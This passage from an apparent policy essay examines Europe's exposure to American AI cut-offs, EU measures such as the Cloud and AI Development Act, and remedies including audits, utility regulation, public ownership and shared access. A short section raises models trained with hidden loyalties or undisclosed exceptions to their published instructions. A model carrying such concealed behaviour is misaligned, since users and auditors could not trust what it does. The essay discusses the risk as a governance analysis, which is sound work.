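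Some of these plans may be excessive. Reiners thinks fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown, because Washington could pressure its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. This is a good reply to the fear of deliberate coercion, but the June suspension harmed Europeans even though it wasn't meant to coerce them. The Record reports that the US later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, then withdrew the restrictions. European governments therefore have a reason to prepare even if they trust American intentions.

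After the suspension, the president of the European AI Forum, an industry body, said of AI that "those who do not control it will be controlled by it". He urged governments to buy more European AI, which would benefit his organisation. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) share the worry about dependence but warn against rejecting American technology without enough chips, energy and talent to replace it.

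### What the EU had adopted by December 2026

By December, much of the EU's response to cut-offs was still only planned. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted in July, has no legal force. In it, the Commission promised a "Blueprint" by the end of the year on how European organisations can get access to AI with advanced cyber abilities. The Blueprint is supposed to set out what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew such a system, but it won't place new duties on suppliers. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states.

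The main legislative proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June. It was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty.

According to *Cloud*, an article in the German publication digital-magazin, level 1 would require data to stay in European data centres. Level 2 would require that no government outside the EU could switch the service off remotely, and level 3 would also require European ownership and staff. The Commission expects level 1 to cover 70% of government data, so most of that data would lack protection against a foreign cut-off. Even at level 2, a ministry would need a model it could keep running on the protected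 computers.

On 11 November the members leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal presented changes to it, which Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says are not yet Parliament's final position. The changes would make private operators in vital sectors assess whether critical activities need level 2 or above, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Some companies, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposed law discriminatory. The European Pirate Party instead fears that easier permits for data centres will strengthen American companies, because the draft doesn't restrict who may build them.

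The EU has moved a little faster on funding. In April the Commission hired four mostly European groups of companies to provide cloud services for its own use. Al Bayan's *قيود التصدير الأمريكية تشعل سباق السيادة التكنولوجية بأوروبا* (2026) puts the EU's sovereign cloud contracts at €180 million. In July the Commission invited bids to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for which it hopes to raise €20 billion in public and private money (Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026)). In November it proposed a fund to invest in European technology companies, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*.

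The Commission has moved towards Röttger's position on whether to build the most advanced models. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe needn't develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, argued in a report on 30 November that Europe should use its strength in engineering and industrial data (The Straits Times, *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*).

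Snabe also wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, but his report is only advisory (Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*). Al Bayan gives the target as 36 gigawatts and Europe's present capacity as one to two gigawatts, so Europe would need 18 to 36 times its present capacity in about four years.

### Dividing control within a company

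An AI company could require several people's approval for any change to a model's training or instructions, and for any decision to cut off a large customer. If each of three people would approve a corrupt order one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. But if the chief executive chose all three for their loyalty, they might well all approve it.

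After someone changed Grok's instructions without permission in May 2025, xAI promised more checks on such changes and said it would publish the instructions. Users can compare published instructions with what a system does, but a company could still train the system to make exceptions that the instructions don't mention.

Forethought recommends that auditors look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it. It also recommends that several independent groups test whether models follow the published rules, and that security be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering. These measures would slow urgent repairs and give outsiders access to valuable secrets. The auditors would also need AI expertise close to the developer's own.

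A powerful leader might remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but replies that one person can't remove certain safeguards alone, such as government oversight. It also thinks some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could help by preventing one.

### Public utilities and public ownership

Governments could also regulate AI companies as they do electricity suppliers, by requiring them to serve every customer on published terms and to justify price rises and disconnections. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose rules of this kind in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also suggest separating businesses in different layers of the industry, so that a cloud company couldn't favour its own AI models over a competitor's.

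American states have used such powers since the nineteenth century. In 1871 Illinois limited what Chicago's grain elevators could charge for storage, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the limit because the public depended on the elevators.

Regulating AI companies like utilities would restrict cut-offs and high prices better than it would restrict steering users through the AI's answers. A regulator would find it much harder to judge whether an answer about pensions was fair than to measure the voltage of electricity. A duty to serve everyone could also prevent an AI company from refusing dangerous customers. The regulator might also depend on the companies for technical knowledge, or write rules that suit existing companies and keep new ones out.

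Under public ownership, a government could run an AI system without answering to shareholders. Swiss public institutions released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. It is much less capable than the leading commercial models, but its developers published the weights, so anyone who downloads them can keep using the model whatever the Swiss government decides.

If the government had kept the weights secret, public ownership would only have changed who controlled the model. Someone would still decide what it said and who could use it, but that person would answer to a minister instead of investors. Voters might be able to remove the minister, which is an advantage over a private monopoly. Yet the minister could also use the system to stay in office. In 2016, a Polish law let a minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. International election observers later found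 that public television had served as a campaign tool for the incumbent president.

An independent board with long terms could make this kind of interference harder, as it does at some public broadcasters. But the board would have some control itself, and a parliament could still replace it by changing the law. Public ownership therefore makes the control premise false only if it also divides control or gives away copies of the AI.

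### What outside rules can compel

Forethought's recommendations to governments address the fourth premise, the absence of checks. It wants governments to use contracts and laws to make developers adopt its safeguards, and to train experts in both the executive and the legislature so that each branch can check what AI projects are doing. It also says that government AI shouldn't serve one party's interests, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against putting all frontier development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce some other danger.

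Nobody has to follow these recommendations until a government adopts them, and several would limit the power of that government's leader. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to agree now, because they don't yet know who might use AI against them. That argument is less persuasive to a president who expects to control the best systems himself.

The EU already has binding rules for the makers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU market, the Commission can demand information, examine the model and order the developer to reduce the risk. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or tell it to restrict or withdraw the model.

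None of these powers lets the Commission order a company to keep supplying Europe. If the American government ordered another cut-off, the Commission could punish the supplier but probably couldn't make it defy the order. The Commission can do more about steering, because it can examine the model, but it would need auditors who could recognise a subtle bias.

The United States has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

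An auditor who published an unfavourable report could still embarrass a company into changing. But the accord can't force a company to accept the auditor's advice, or to stay in the accord if a competitor leaves. It also does little to restrain the president, who said he would choose who oversees it.

### Spreading AI and restricting it

Two of the remedies, open-weight models and shared access, let more people use capable AI. This makes it harder for a few people to dominate everyone else, but easier for a criminal to obtain a dangerous tool.

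The strongest argument for spreading AI is that a group can't easily overpower people who have comparable systems. For this reason, Forethought wants developers to share advanced capabilities with several independent parties. Defenders also need these capabilities. *Anthropic Embargo* (2026), a statement by the German internet industry association eco, points out that powerful models help people find and repair weaknesses in software. If open models will soon catch up anyway, as the Commission's action plan suggests, restrictions mostly delay access, which will hurt honest users more than criminals who ignore the rules.

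The strongest argument for restricting AI is that a single malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The Commission acknowledges that safety can justify limiting access, though it complains that companies don't explain who gets access. Delaying wider release can also give organisations time to repair their software, as Anthropic intended when it limited access to Claude Mythos.

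As more people get access to a dangerous system, the risk that nobody is left to resist its misuse falls much faster than the risk that somebody misuses it rises. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of misusing it, independently of the others. With one holder, there is a 1% chance that the system is misused and no other holder can resist. With three, the chance that all of them misuse it is one in a million, while the chance that at least one does is about 3%. With 300, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

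If the holders are independent, sharing a dangerous system with a few of them gives most of the protection against concentrated power without most of the added risk of misuse. This favours giving such systems to several separately controlled bodies before anyone publishes the weights. Less dangerous models are better candidates for open release, since work such as administering benefits doesn't require a model that can break into computer systems. In practice, it is hard to separate dangerous models from less dangerous ones, because the skill that lets a model repair code also helps it find ways to attack that code.

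Limited sharing leaves everyone else dependent on the few who have access, and gives power to whoever chooses those few. A government could give access only to loyal companies, or a company could deny it to its critics. The Commission wants its Blueprint to set clear criteria for access, which would make favouritism easier to notice. But American companies and officials would still decide whether to follow those criteria.
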